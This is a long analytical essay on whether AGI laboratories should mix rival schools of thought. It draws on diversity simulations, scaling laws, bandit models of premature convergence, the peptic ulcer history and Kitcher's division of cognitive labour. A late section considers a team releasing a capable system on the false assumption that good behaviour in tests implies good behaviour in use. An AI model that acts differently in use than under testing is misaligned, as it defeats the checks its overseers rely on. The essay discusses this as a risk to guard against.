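A direct test favours Singer. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues built teams that repeated as few step lengths as possible. These teams beat random ones at every setting they compared. Random selection evidently helps because it usually produces a team with many different methods, and deliberate selection can do that better.

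### When the best solvers win

Grim and colleagues first repeated the original simulation with teams of nine, and random teams won 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But the researchers doubted that the losing teams consisted of experts, because the "best" solvers had mostly been lucky. A solver that did well on one random ring did not reliably do well on another (the correlation between its scores on two rings was only 0.16).

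They then made the terrain smoother by giving random values only to positions some distance apart and joining these with rough slopes. The smoothing factor is the average distance between these positions. At a factor of 1 the correlation jumped to 0.89, and at 4 it reached 0.98, so some solvers now had a skill that carried over from one ring to the next. With steps of up to 12, the random teams won only while the factor was below 4. Beyond that, the best solvers won by small but consistent margins, such as 0.760 to 0.756 at a factor of 6.

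Random teams again beat teams of the best solvers when solvers could choose from more step lengths. With a smoothing factor of 8, this happened once steps could be as long as 24. As a rough rule, random teams won if the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. With more methods to choose from, a team of the best solvers covers a smaller share of them.

Teams that mixed top solvers with random ones also did well. In relays on fairly smooth terrain, teams of seven or eight top solvers and one or two random ones beat teams of nine top solvers. Grim and colleagues also ran tournaments, in which all members search at once and then restart from the highest position anyone has found. The best teams in these tournaments had three or four top solvers among their nine members. For a director, this points towards adding a few people with other methods to a strong core rather than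 replacing it.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concluded more sceptically that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. The exact crossover points deserve little weight, but the dependence on terrain is easier to trust because the ring of ten shows it too, by simple arithmetic.

### Do rival schools fit the model?

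The first assumption Romaniega lists is that all solvers agree on the value of every solution. The relay depends on this, because each member has to accept the previous member's result as an improvement. Rival schools often disagree about what counts as an improvement. A connectionist may welcome a network that answers more questions correctly, while a logician may see no progress because nobody can inspect the network's reasoning.

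In the ring of ten, suppose A thinks position 9 is worth only 60 and refuses B's move there from position 7, which is worth 80. If B's valuation is correct and the team moves only when both agree, the pair's average falls from 87 to 81. That is still better than two copies of A, but each further disagreement may lower the average further.

Michelini and Osorio, in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, simulated this kind of disagreement in communities of 30 scientists. A research approach consisted of ten either-or choices, and the value of each choice depended on some of the others. The scientists agreed on some of these values and disagreed on the rest. Those with different standards rarely settled on the same approach. Yet once they disagreed on about 30% of the values, they ended up more satisfied than scientists who all shared one standard. This result required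 everyone to share every approach they tried with everyone else, including the ones they rejected, since an approach that one scientist rejected might suit another.

That is a good reason for rival schools to publish their failures. It is weaker support for a mixed team, because Michelini and Osorio measured success by how satisfied each scientist was with their own approach, and people who build a single system cannot each keep a different approach. The simulation also left out the effort of understanding someone with different standards.

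Hong and Page did consider that effort. They distinguish a person's perspective, which is how they represent a problem, from their heuristic, which is how they search for solutions. In the simulation above, the solvers shared a perspective and differed only in their heuristics. Hong and Page also mention another experiment, with varied perspectives, that gave similar results. They suggest that firms may want people with similar perspectives and varied heuristics, because people with different perspectives may struggle to understand one another's solutions. In AI, this sounds much like a single-school team with high expertise diversity.

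In the simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) found that it was best to mix people who differed in ability. When people differed in knowledge, clustering similar people worked best in the long run because it kept the whole community varied. Schools differ in both ability and knowledge, so the result does not settle who should be on the same team.

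Huang points out other simplifications: solvers can search for as long as they like at no cost, and they always know exactly how good a solution is. An AI laboratory may be able to afford only a few very large training runs a year, and it can misjudge the results. Assuming perfect judgment may understate the value of variety, since Huang found that random errors in judging solutions increased the advantage of diverse groups. Assuming free search probably overstates it, because every unusual idea a laboratory tests uses money it could have spent on a more promising one.

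### What landscape does AGI research have?

If the terrain is smooth, a laboratory mainly needs people who climb well. The best evidence for smoothness comes from scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's error falls as its developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power they use. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described such laws for language models in 2020. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

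error = *E* + *A* / *P*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *P* is the number of adjustable values in the network and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large *P* and *D* became, and *A* and *B* are constants. The researchers estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Doubling the size of the network therefore cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the third by about 18%. They used such estimates to design Chinchilla, a model that outperformed one four times its size trained with a similar amount of computing power.

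Developers can thus estimate from small models how much a large one will improve, which would be impossible on random terrain. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that this recipe has worked, but think it has narrowed the field's attention to enlarging single models. Their case for variety assumes rugged terrain, where many solutions look promising but lead nowhere. They also write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups can be expected to beat experts on sufficiently difficult problems. That claim is too broad, because Singer and Grim had earlier found that the result depends on the terrain and on the range of available methods.

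Scaling laws describe one family of designs, so steady improvement within that family doesn't show whether a different design would do better. They also measure accuracy in predicting text, which may differ from general intelligence. In 2024 OpenAI reported another steady improvement, this time after adding a different kind of training, reinforcement learning. Its o1 model's scores on competition mathematics rose as the company used more computing power for that training and for working through each answer.

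A team can make false assumptions even on smooth terrain. Kaplan's group had advised developers with more computing power to spend most of it on larger networks, which was an expensive mistake. Hoffmann's group, who were also connectionists, corrected it by measuring more carefully and found that network size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

*Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) uses a landscape in which each solution is a series of choices. If the value of each choice is independent of the others, there is one peak, and a searcher can reach it by improving one choice at a time. The more the choices depend on one another, the more false peaks there are. It would therefore be evidence that AGI research is rugged if changes that are useless or harmful separately often proved valuable together.

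Connectionists have found at least one such case. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft compared image-recognition networks of 18 and 34 layers. Adding layers alone raised the error slightly, from 27.9% to 28.5%. Adding shortcut connections between layers of the smaller network made almost no difference. Doing both cut the error to 25.0%. A team that tested one change at a time might have rejected both and missed the better design, although here a team from a single school of thought found it.

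Stronger evidence would be a rival design that starts out worse than today's models and overtakes them after comparable investment, or a scaling curve that flattens while another approach keeps improving. The test that Grim and colleagues used suggests that, on rugged terrain, methods that succeed on one problem should often fail on the next. So far the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has done well on text, images and sound, which points towards smoother terrain. But no other school has received comparable investment, so nobody knows how well another approach could do with it.

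Even on rugged terrain, a team may not need rival schools to keep exploring. Wu simulated communities of 100 agents who all searched in the same way and sometimes copied one another. When everyone copied the best solution they knew of, the community often settled on a false peak. When they copied any solution better than their own, chosen at random, they explored more of the terrain and usually found better solutions, but they took longer to agree.

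## The objection that disagreement slows a team down

The main objection to a mixed team is that its members will spend time arguing about foundations while a single-school team gets on with the work. Exploring takes time, and a team racing to build AGI may have little of it.

Thomas Kuhn gave the classic defence of agreement in "The Essential Tension", a 1959 lecture at a conference on scientific talent. Many people there admired divergent thinking, the readiness to depart from accepted ideas. Kuhn replied that scientists need convergent thinking just as much. Before Newton, for example, several schools disagreed about what light is, and writers had to keep defending their own foundations. Once most of them accepted a common theory, they could take the foundations for granted and work on details that only a specialist would care about.

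Kuhn thought this narrow work was also the surest route to new theories. Researchers who share precise expectations notice when a result departs from them, and keep working on the discrepancy because they are confident their theory should explain it. Nineteenth-century astronomers who trusted Newton's theory of gravity found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than the theory predicts. A less committed group probably would not have measured so small a difference. This seems to contradict Feyerabend's view that rival theories expose errors, but both men could be right, since committed Newtonians found the discrepancy and Einstein's rival theory explained it.

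Kuhn qualified his argument in two ways that matter for AGI. He noted that the profession needs both tradition and innovation, but a single scientist need not combine them. He also suspected that inventors need a different temperament from basic scientists, and much of the work on AGI is closer to invention than to basic science.

### What a mixed team pays for

Members of rival schools often use words such as "reasoning" in different senses, and they may not discover a misunderstanding until they try to connect their parts of the system. They also lack an agreed test of success, so an experiment may fail to settle its question, and the team then has to revisit the decision. Because later design choices depend on earlier ones, a team that reopens January's choice in October may have to discard most of the work in between. In the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups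 that disagreed talked for much longer, even though they had only one decision to make. A manager can reduce the delay by getting the team to agree in advance which results would justify reopening a decision, but rivals may find that hard to agree on too.

The effect of dividing a laboratory's computing power is easier to estimate. In the formula that Hoffmann's group fitted to language models, one part of the error shrinks as the network grows and another shrinks as the training text grows. Training takes computing power roughly proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the amount of text. If a laboratory gives half its computing power to a rival design and reduces the network and the text in equal proportion, each shrinks by a factor of √2. The first part of the error then rises by a factor of 2^(0.34/2), or about 12.5%, and the second by a factor of 2^(0.28/2), or about 10%.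 If the rival design gets only a tenth of the computing power, both parts rise by less than 2%.

If the laboratory's computing power doubles every year, splitting it evenly between the main project and a rival approach sets the main project back a year, while giving the rival a tenth sets it back about eight weeks. Small tests of a rival idea therefore cause fairly little delay. But a rival school may believe, perhaps correctly, that its design will look good only at full scale.

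### A model of agreeing too soon

Quick agreement has a cost of its own. A group may settle on an inferior option before anyone has tested the better one enough, which is known as premature convergence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), studied this danger with a model that he took from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It is called a bandit model, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler can learn how often a machine pays out only by playing it. It works as follows:

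1. Researchers choose between two options. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B succeeds with probability 0.501, but the researchers know only that the figure is either 0.501 or 0.499.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better.
3. In each round, every researcher tries the option they think better 1,000 times.
4. They look at their own results and those of their neighbours, meaning the colleagues they are in contact with, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
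5. The process ends when everyone has chosen A or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that B is better.

Trying A teaches nobody anything about B. Once everyone has switched to A, no new evidence can bring them back.

Zollman illustrates the problem with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. Researchers C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each discouraging result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The table gives each researcher's degree of belief that the new treatment is better.

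| Researcher | Before the experiments | After seeing only their own results | After seeing both C's and D's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If they share their results, all four fall below 0.5 and abandon the better treatment for good. If they don't, D keeps testing that treatment and may discover that the first results were misleading. C and D will both be unlucky like this 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

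Zollman then ran simulations with up to about ten researchers. In some groups the researchers formed a ring and each heard only from the two beside them, while in others everyone heard from everyone. The rings found the better option more often, but the fully connected groups were faster. In a later replication with ten researchers, the ring succeeded in about 97% of runs and the fully connected group in about 89%.

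Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Of the five most accurate networks of six, four had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links. Well-connected groups gave up on B more easily. When only one researcher was still trying B, a fully connected group of six was almost three times as likely as the most accurate network to stop trying it in the next round.

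The sparse groups benefit from transient diversity, a period in which a community keeps testing several options before it settles on one. A mixed team does not automatically have this. Its members see all of one another's results, as in the fully connected group, where differences of opinion soon disappear. But real rivals are usually more stubborn than these simulated researchers. In later simulations Zollman gave researchers very firm initial beliefs, and the fully connected groups became the most accurate because nobody gave up an option too quickly.

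A director therefore faces a trade-off when hiring rivals. Those who are easy to persuade will agree quickly, possibly on the wrong design, while those who are hard to persuade will keep testing both designs, which will slow the team down.

### The dispute over peptic ulcers

Zollman's historical example was research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, researchers disagreed about whether bacteria or acid caused them. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. Zollman argues that so many people read and believed this study that researchers abandoned the bacterial theory and pursued the mistaken acid theory for about 30 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial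 theory in the 1980s after finding *Helicobacter pylori* in patients' stomachs. Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria to convince sceptics, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Palmer's role in this story is now in doubt. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years just before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of these discussed the idea in any detail. By contrast, 145 contained some form of the word "acid". Most researchers had apparently dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published anything against it.

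They had several reasons. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had learned to treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which seemed to work. Many doctors in the 1940s also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers. The search covered only one database and one language, so the bacterial theory may have survived longer elsewhere. The evidence is still better than any earlier writers offered for Palmer's influence.

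Radomski and colleagues also question the general lesson. A flawed study that everyone reads may mislead more people, but is also more likely to reach someone who notices the flaw. Two researchers had pointed out the problem with the stain before 1954, in a paper that Palmer cited. Radomski and colleagues argue that it is hard to find any other case in which scientists abandoned a better theory mainly because a misleading result had spread too widely.

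The ulcer case is still a good example of a field that neglected a correct theory for decades. It is less clear that a mixed team would have done better. Syphilis researchers routinely used a silver stain that makes spiral bacteria visible, so a colleague from that specialty might have caught Palmer's mistake. But that would have been a benefit of diverse expertise rather than of rival views, since the colleague could have believed in the acid theory as firmly as everyone else.

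### How far the model applies

The advantage of sparse communication is also sensitive to the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when option B succeeded 51% of the time instead of 50.1%, and it disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when researchers collected more data in each round.

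In large communities, the ring was only slightly more accurate and took much longer. With 100 researchers and B back at 50.1%, the fully connected community was right in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right in every run but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is difficult, because there are few researchers, little data or almost no difference between the options. Even then, they think it odd to help people short of data by giving them less. They would prefer that researchers either keep testing an option that looks worse or agree on how much evidence they need before dropping one. Continued testing can even reverse Zollman's result. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, fully connected groups did better than rings once researchers often tried the option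 they thought worse.

The reversal makes sense because the danger in Zollman's model comes from people who stop collecting evidence about B. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, describes an earlier simulation by Igor Douven in which all agents received evidence whatever they believed. Agents who averaged their opinions with those of like-minded colleagues took longer than agents who ignored one another, but ended up closer to the truth. In the paper's own bandit simulations, moving towards an opponent's opinion harmed a group only if its members always tested their current favourite instead of continuing to explore.

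As a compromise, a mixed team could agree on a main design and still reserve a tenth of its computing power for the one it rejected, which would delay the main project by about eight weeks, by the estimate above. Members could also copy any solution better than their own, as the agents did in Wu's simulations, instead of always copying the best. This would delay convergence without hiding results from anyone.

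AGI research has some features of the difficult case. Few laboratories can afford the largest training runs, and each of those can afford only a few. But in the bandit model, option B's success rate never changes, whereas an AI method may perform badly for years and then improve as people work on it, as neural networks did. Even plentiful, accurate early data would have made neural networks look like a poor choice. To avoid this kind of mistake, a team has to invest in a method while it performs worse than its rivals, which is harder to justify to a board of directors than waiting for a larger sample.

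### When the disagreement never ends

A group that delays agreement for too long may never agree. When Zollman's simulated researchers had both very firm beliefs and few neighbours, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor found a similar pattern with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A mild bias made simulated communities more accurate by keeping both options under test, but a strong bias divided them into camps that ignored each other's evidence. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of such models, Zollman warns that several ways of preserving diversity are especially likely to polarise a community.

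A lasting division does harm because some people go on using the inferior option. Division can also help outsiders who benefit from doubt. Tobacco companies, for example, funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

People can remain divided even if they share all their data. The simulated researchers of Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, want to choose the better option but also like to do what their neighbours do. If *a* neighbours chose option A in the last round and *b* neighbours chose option B, a researcher values the options as follows:

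value of A = *k* × (*a* − *b*) + estimated success rate of A

value of B = *k* × (*b* − *a*) + estimated success rate of B

where *k* is the strength of the wish to conform. One of their networks consists of two close-knit groups joined by a single link. Suppose each group has six members, and one group uses A while the other uses B. The person in the first group who has the outside link has five neighbours using A and one using B. For that person, conformity adds 4*k* to the value of A and subtracts 4*k* from the value of B. They will switch only if they think B's success rate is more than 8*k* higher. If *k* is 0.02, B has to look more than 16 percentage points better. Their five colleagues have no neighbours who use B, so for them it has to look more than 20 points better.

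Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity generally made communities less accurate. A mixed team could easily take the shape of their divided network, with members of each school talking mostly to each other and one person carrying results between the schools. The team would then have most of the drawbacks of disagreement and few of its benefits.

### The price of delay

Whether greater accuracy is worth waiting for depends partly on the competition. Suppose a single-school team needs one year and has a 0.6 chance of producing a design that works, while a mixed team needs two years and has a 0.8 chance. Let *s* be the chance that a team gets through a year without a competitor overtaking it. The faster team succeeds with probability 0.6*s* and the slower team with probability 0.8*s*². The slower team does better only if

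0.8*s*² > 0.6*s*, which means *s* > 0.75.

| Chance of not being overtaken in a year (*s*) | Faster team succeeds | Slower team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Nobody knows the probabilities for an AGI team, but the calculation shows that the length of the delay matters. If the mixed team needs only three extra months, it does better whenever *s* is above 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. A director who can keep arguments short may therefore do better with a mixed team even in a fierce race.

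Another factor is whether the faster team can try again. Suppose it can recognise a failure at the end of the first year and make a second attempt in the next, with a chance *q* of success. Its total chance becomes 0.6*s* + 0.4*qs*², and the slower team does better only if

*s* > 0.6 / (0.8 − 0.4*q*).

If *q* is 0.5 or more, the slower team cannot do better at any value of *s*, so teams that learn from their failures should usually move fast. But if the first design failed because of an assumption everyone on the team shares, they may well make the same mistake again. If *q* is only 0.1, the threshold for *s* is about 0.79, close to the original figure. The case for accepting a year's delay is strongest for errors that a single-school team would not recognise even after failing, which are the errors that rivals are supposed to catch.

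Society may weigh the delay differently. A company that finishes second may lose most of its investment, whereas the public can benefit from a working design whoever builds it. For the public, *s* matters less than *d*, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps for each year of waiting. If society had to choose one of the two teams, the original calculation would apply with *d* in place of *s*, and the slower team would be the better choice if *d* were above 0.75. Governments commonly discount future benefits by only a few per cent a year, which puts *d* well above 0.9. A delay that would ruin a company may therefore be acceptable to everyone else, unless the need is urgent. Mistakes can also harm outsiders. During the long neglect of the bacterial theory of ulcers, for instance, patients' symptoms kept returning when they stopped taking antacids.

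Competing teams will probably explore less than would be best for society. As Zollman explains, exploration is a kind of public good, because whoever tests an unpromising option uses their own resources while everyone can learn from the result. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that rewards for being first can draw some scientists to less popular approaches, and public funders can pay for such work directly. Under either method, the explorers can work outside the teams that are racing.

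## Mixed teams or separate rival teams

The benefits of variety across a field do not by themselves justify mixed teams if researchers exploring other approaches can work outside the main teams. Philosophers call spreading researchers over several approaches the division of cognitive labour, and they have worked out roughly how many people each approach should get.

### How many researchers each approach should get

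In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined that on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured the phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked only on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched that afternoon. Each would have acted reasonably, but the community would have abandoned one theory entirely because of a tiny difference in the evidence. Kitcher thought it better for some scientists to keep working on the weaker theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, most geologists rejected continental drift because the forces it required seemed impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few others went on developing the theory, which turned out to be right. Du Toit did this in South Africa, without being on a team with his opponents.

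Suppose that exactly one of two approaches to a problem can succeed, with odds of 0.7 for the favourite and 0.3 for the other. If *n* researchers work on the right approach, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/10), so each extra person adds less than the one before. With 30 researchers, *n* of them on the favourite, the chance that somebody succeeds is

0.7 × (1 − e^(−*n*/10)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(30 − *n*)/10))

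| Researchers on the favourite | Researchers on the other approach | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 26 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 11 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.78 |

Moving 11 people off the favourite lowers its contribution by only 0.07, because the remaining 19 are enough to give it a good chance. The same 11 people add 0.20 when they work on the other approach. With these figures, Kitcher's formula for the best number of people on the favourite is *n* = 15 + 5 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 19. Putting everyone on the favourite is best only if its probability is above about 0.95.

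### How mixed teams can make a field less varied

Suppose 19 of the 30 researchers belong to the school behind the favourite and 11 to its rival. If they work in single-school teams, they already have the best split, and their chance of success is 0.80.

Now suppose someone forms three mixed teams of ten, each with six or seven people from the larger school. Each team has to build one system, so its members vote, and all three teams choose the favourite. Although every team is as varied as it could be, all 30 researchers now work on the same approach, and their chance of success falls to 0.67.

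The mixed teams could make up the loss if their discussions helped them pick the right approach about 84% of the time, instead of the 70% they get by backing the favourite. The groups in the pilot-selection experiment improved by more than that when their members disagreed, but they could find the best candidate by pooling facts they already had, whereas nobody has the decisive facts early in a research programme.

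Kitcher's model also leaves out the main reason for wanting a mixed team, which is that rivals can catch each other's mistakes and combine their methods. In the model, a researcher who joins an approach only adds to the number of people working on it. The example is therefore not evidence that mixed teams work badly, but it does show that a director who hires rivals to explore more approaches has to let some of them build something different.

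### Whether researchers spread out by themselves

Kitcher then asked what would happen if scientists cared only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful approach had an equal chance of winning it. If all 30 work on the likelier approach, each has a chance of about 0.022. Someone who switches alone to the other approach has a chance of 0.029, so people start to switch. They stop when 26 are on the likelier approach and 4 on the other, which gives the community a 0.75 chance of success. Selfish researchers therefore do better as a group than researchers who all back the likelier approach, though not as well as they would if a good planner divided them.

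In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule allocates resources efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. Rubin and Schneider explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that, on his account, scientists weigh an approach's odds of success against the credit they could expect, so they do not all choose the most promising one.

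Such calculations require scientists to know a good deal about the odds and what everyone else is doing. Kitcher admitted this but thought that scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are working on an approach. But Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argued that the results of Kitcher's and Strevens's models fail under slightly weaker assumptions, a criticism Weisberg mentions in the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*.

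Rubin and Schneider object that credit goes to the person whom most scientists happen to associate with a discovery. In 1932 John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann found a flaw in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed, and John Bell received the credit after finding it again in 1964. For a field that relies on separate groups to correct one another, the delay is more worrying than the misplaced credit, because an outside critic's correction made no difference for almost 30 years.

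Rewarding only the winner can also tempt scientists to cut corners, according to one of the makers of a simulation of scientists competing to publish first (ASU News, *How evolution can change science for the better*, 2021). Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that it also systematically discourages them from repeating one another's experiments. Rival organisations may therefore have little reason to check each other's work, even if they are well placed to do so.

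Kummerfeld and Zollman used simulations in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016) to challenge the common belief that scientists do best when left alone. The simulated scientists explored less than would have been best for the community, because exploration is a public good. Suppose testing an unlikely hypothesis takes 1 unit of a laboratory's resources and has a one-in-ten chance of a discovery worth 5 units to each of ten laboratories. On average the field gains 5 units from the test, but the laboratory that runs it gains only half a unit, less than it spent. Each laboratory will therefore leave the test to the others.

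### When an approach needs a minimum number of people

The case for splitting depends on small groups being able to achieve something. If no approach works with fewer than 25 people, the split of 19 and 11 has no chance of success, and the best plan for 30 researchers is to put everyone on the favourite. With 50 researchers, splitting is better again, because 25 on each approach gives a 0.92 chance of success, compared with 0.70 for putting everyone on the favourite.

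Kitcher considered a smoother version in which progress is slow until an approach has enough people, then fast, then slow again. If fewer than half the researchers can fully staff either approach, the community should staff both. If either approach would need everybody, the community should choose the more promising one. He also noted that a researcher who switches approaches alone achieves nothing in this situation, so several people have to move together. A laboratory head who can take a whole group along may therefore make a field more flexible.

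Companies can move people this way, but they may not want to. Suppose the 50 researchers work for two companies of 25 each. If both companies back the favourite, each has a 0.35 chance of being first. If one switches to the other approach, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 0.70 to 0.92, but its own chance falls to 0.28, so neither switches. With three such companies on the favourite, each has a chance of only 0.23, and one would gain by switching. The variety of approaches in a field may therefore depend on how many organisations can afford to compete. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) also examines ways the priority rule can fail to spread researchers well.

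One of the two companies would switch to the less popular approach if its own staff gave that approach more than about a 0.35 chance of working, and people from the rival school probably rate it that highly. A single-school company with unusual beliefs can therefore add more variety to a field than another company with a balanced mix of views.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, seems to require a project of a minimum size. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A company that can afford only one such run cannot expect to get two competitive systems from two half-sized runs. The minimum applies mostly to finished systems, because a new idea may need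 far less for its first test. In 2017 the larger of the two main transformer models took three and a half days to train on eight processors.

### One mixed team, parallel teams or rival organisations

In a mixed team, rivals can object to a design choice as soon as someone proposes it, when it is still easy to change. They also see the code and the failed experiments. However, they have to agree on one design, which causes delays.

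An organisation can instead run parallel single-school teams, as Los Alamos did with two designs for the atomic bomb. The director of such an organisation is the nearest real equivalent of Kitcher's "philosopher-monarch", who sends researchers wherever they are most useful. The director can enforce the best split of researchers between the teams, make both teams share their failures, and move people when one design falls behind. Kitcher also distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, so a director could assign some connectionists to a symbolic design, though they might put less effort into it than people who believed in it. The larger weakness is that the arrangement depends on one person's judgment. When money runs short, a director will probably cut the team whose assumptions they do not share.

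With rival organisations, no single person can end an approach, and people with opposing views don't have to agree. But the organisations may duplicate each other's work, and they have reasons to keep secrets. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes Wu's version of the bandit model, in which a small group, such as a company's scientists, uses everyone's results without sharing its own. That group reached true beliefs more often, because everyone else had less evidence and so spent longer testing options that looked poor, and only the secretive group had all the results. Wu and O'Connor recommend requiring companies to share more of their research.

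The evidence is mixed on how much contact separate teams should have. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents who searched a rugged landscape of possible solutions and copied the best one among their neighbours. Agents with few neighbours were slower but found better solutions, much as in Zollman's rings. Wu and O'Connor describe an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd that found something similar in people. Groups of six had to develop technologies in stages, each building on earlier ones. When all six saw every innovation, the groups failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Groups split into smaller, partly separate teams were much more likely to reach them, because the teams followed different paths and later combined their discoveries. But Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that sparse contact generally made groups worse at solving problems.

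Timing may matter as much as the number of contacts. In Wu's simulations, agents that copied any better solution did better than agents that copied only the best one in every setting where they copied less often than every round, but this advantage was less reliable when they copied every round. An approach needs time to develop before anyone compares it with its rivals. Parallel teams could allow for this by meeting every few months, whereas members of a mixed team compare ideas every day.

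If rival teams are completely separate, a poor method may survive because only its users judge it. Smaldino and O'Connor (2022), in *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities*, simulated two communities of 100 scientists, one where 95% used an inferior method and one where 95% used a better one. Reviewers gave credit partly for quality and partly for using the reviewer's own method, and scientists copied colleagues who had more credit.

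In the model, a better method could not spread within a single community of strongly biased reviewers, even if it produced three times as much value. It could spread through contact with other communities. In one setting, where reviewers at home were strongly biased and those outside were fairly open-minded, the equations imply that outsiders must do about 35% of the reviewing before the better method earns more credit. That share can be lower if scientists also copy outsiders directly, which had a stronger effect than outside reviewing.

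Smaldino and O'Connor do not conclude that disciplines should merge. In one large community, a new and better method would face the same biased majority everywhere, so some boundaries help protect it until it has enough users. Schools of thought may protect their methods in the same way. The comparison is loose, though, because the model fits separate techniques, such as a statistical test, better than it fits a whole theory of intelligence.

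### When one team's mistake cannot be undone

All of these models concern the risk of missing a discovery. If one organisation backs the wrong approach, another can still succeed, and everyone may benefit. But an AGI team could also do harm. Suppose it releases a very capable system because it assumes that a system that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. If the assumption is false and the damage is permanent, a rival organisation that rejected the assumption cannot undo the damage.

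Suppose five organisations work independently, and each has a 0.3 chance of making an important discovery and a 0.05 chance of releasing a dangerous system because of a false assumption. The chance that at least one makes an important discovery is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. Adding a sixth organisation raises both figures. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them may act even though the others think it unwise.

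The strongest reason for having rivals inside a team is that only insiders are sure to see the design before its release. Suppose internal rivals would catch half of the dangerous assumptions. If all five organisations employ such rivals, the overall chance of a dangerous release falls from 0.23 to 0.12. If only one does, it halves its own risk, but the overall chance falls only to 0.21.

The five organisations may not be independent either. If they all belong to one school, they may share a false assumption. There are then fewer different mistakes to make, so it is less likely that any of them will make one, but the other four are also less likely to notice if one does.

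The argument depends on the disputed premise that a mistake could be irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, argued in 2022 that people would have to make such a system safe on the first critical try. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for people to find and correct many errors. If they are right, the ordinary case for separate rival teams also applies to most safety mistakes.

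### Alternatives to hiring rivals

A laboratory could invite outsiders to review its system before release. Sports science offers some evidence that this would help. Many sports scientists used a statistical method called magnitude-based inference, which statisticians regarded as unsound. Smaldino and O'Connor recount that reviewers in the field kept approving papers that used the method, partly because they used it themselves. When the method's inventors submitted a defence of it to a leading journal, statisticians reviewed the paper and rejected it. The inventors then sent it to another journal, where sports scientists reviewed and accepted it.

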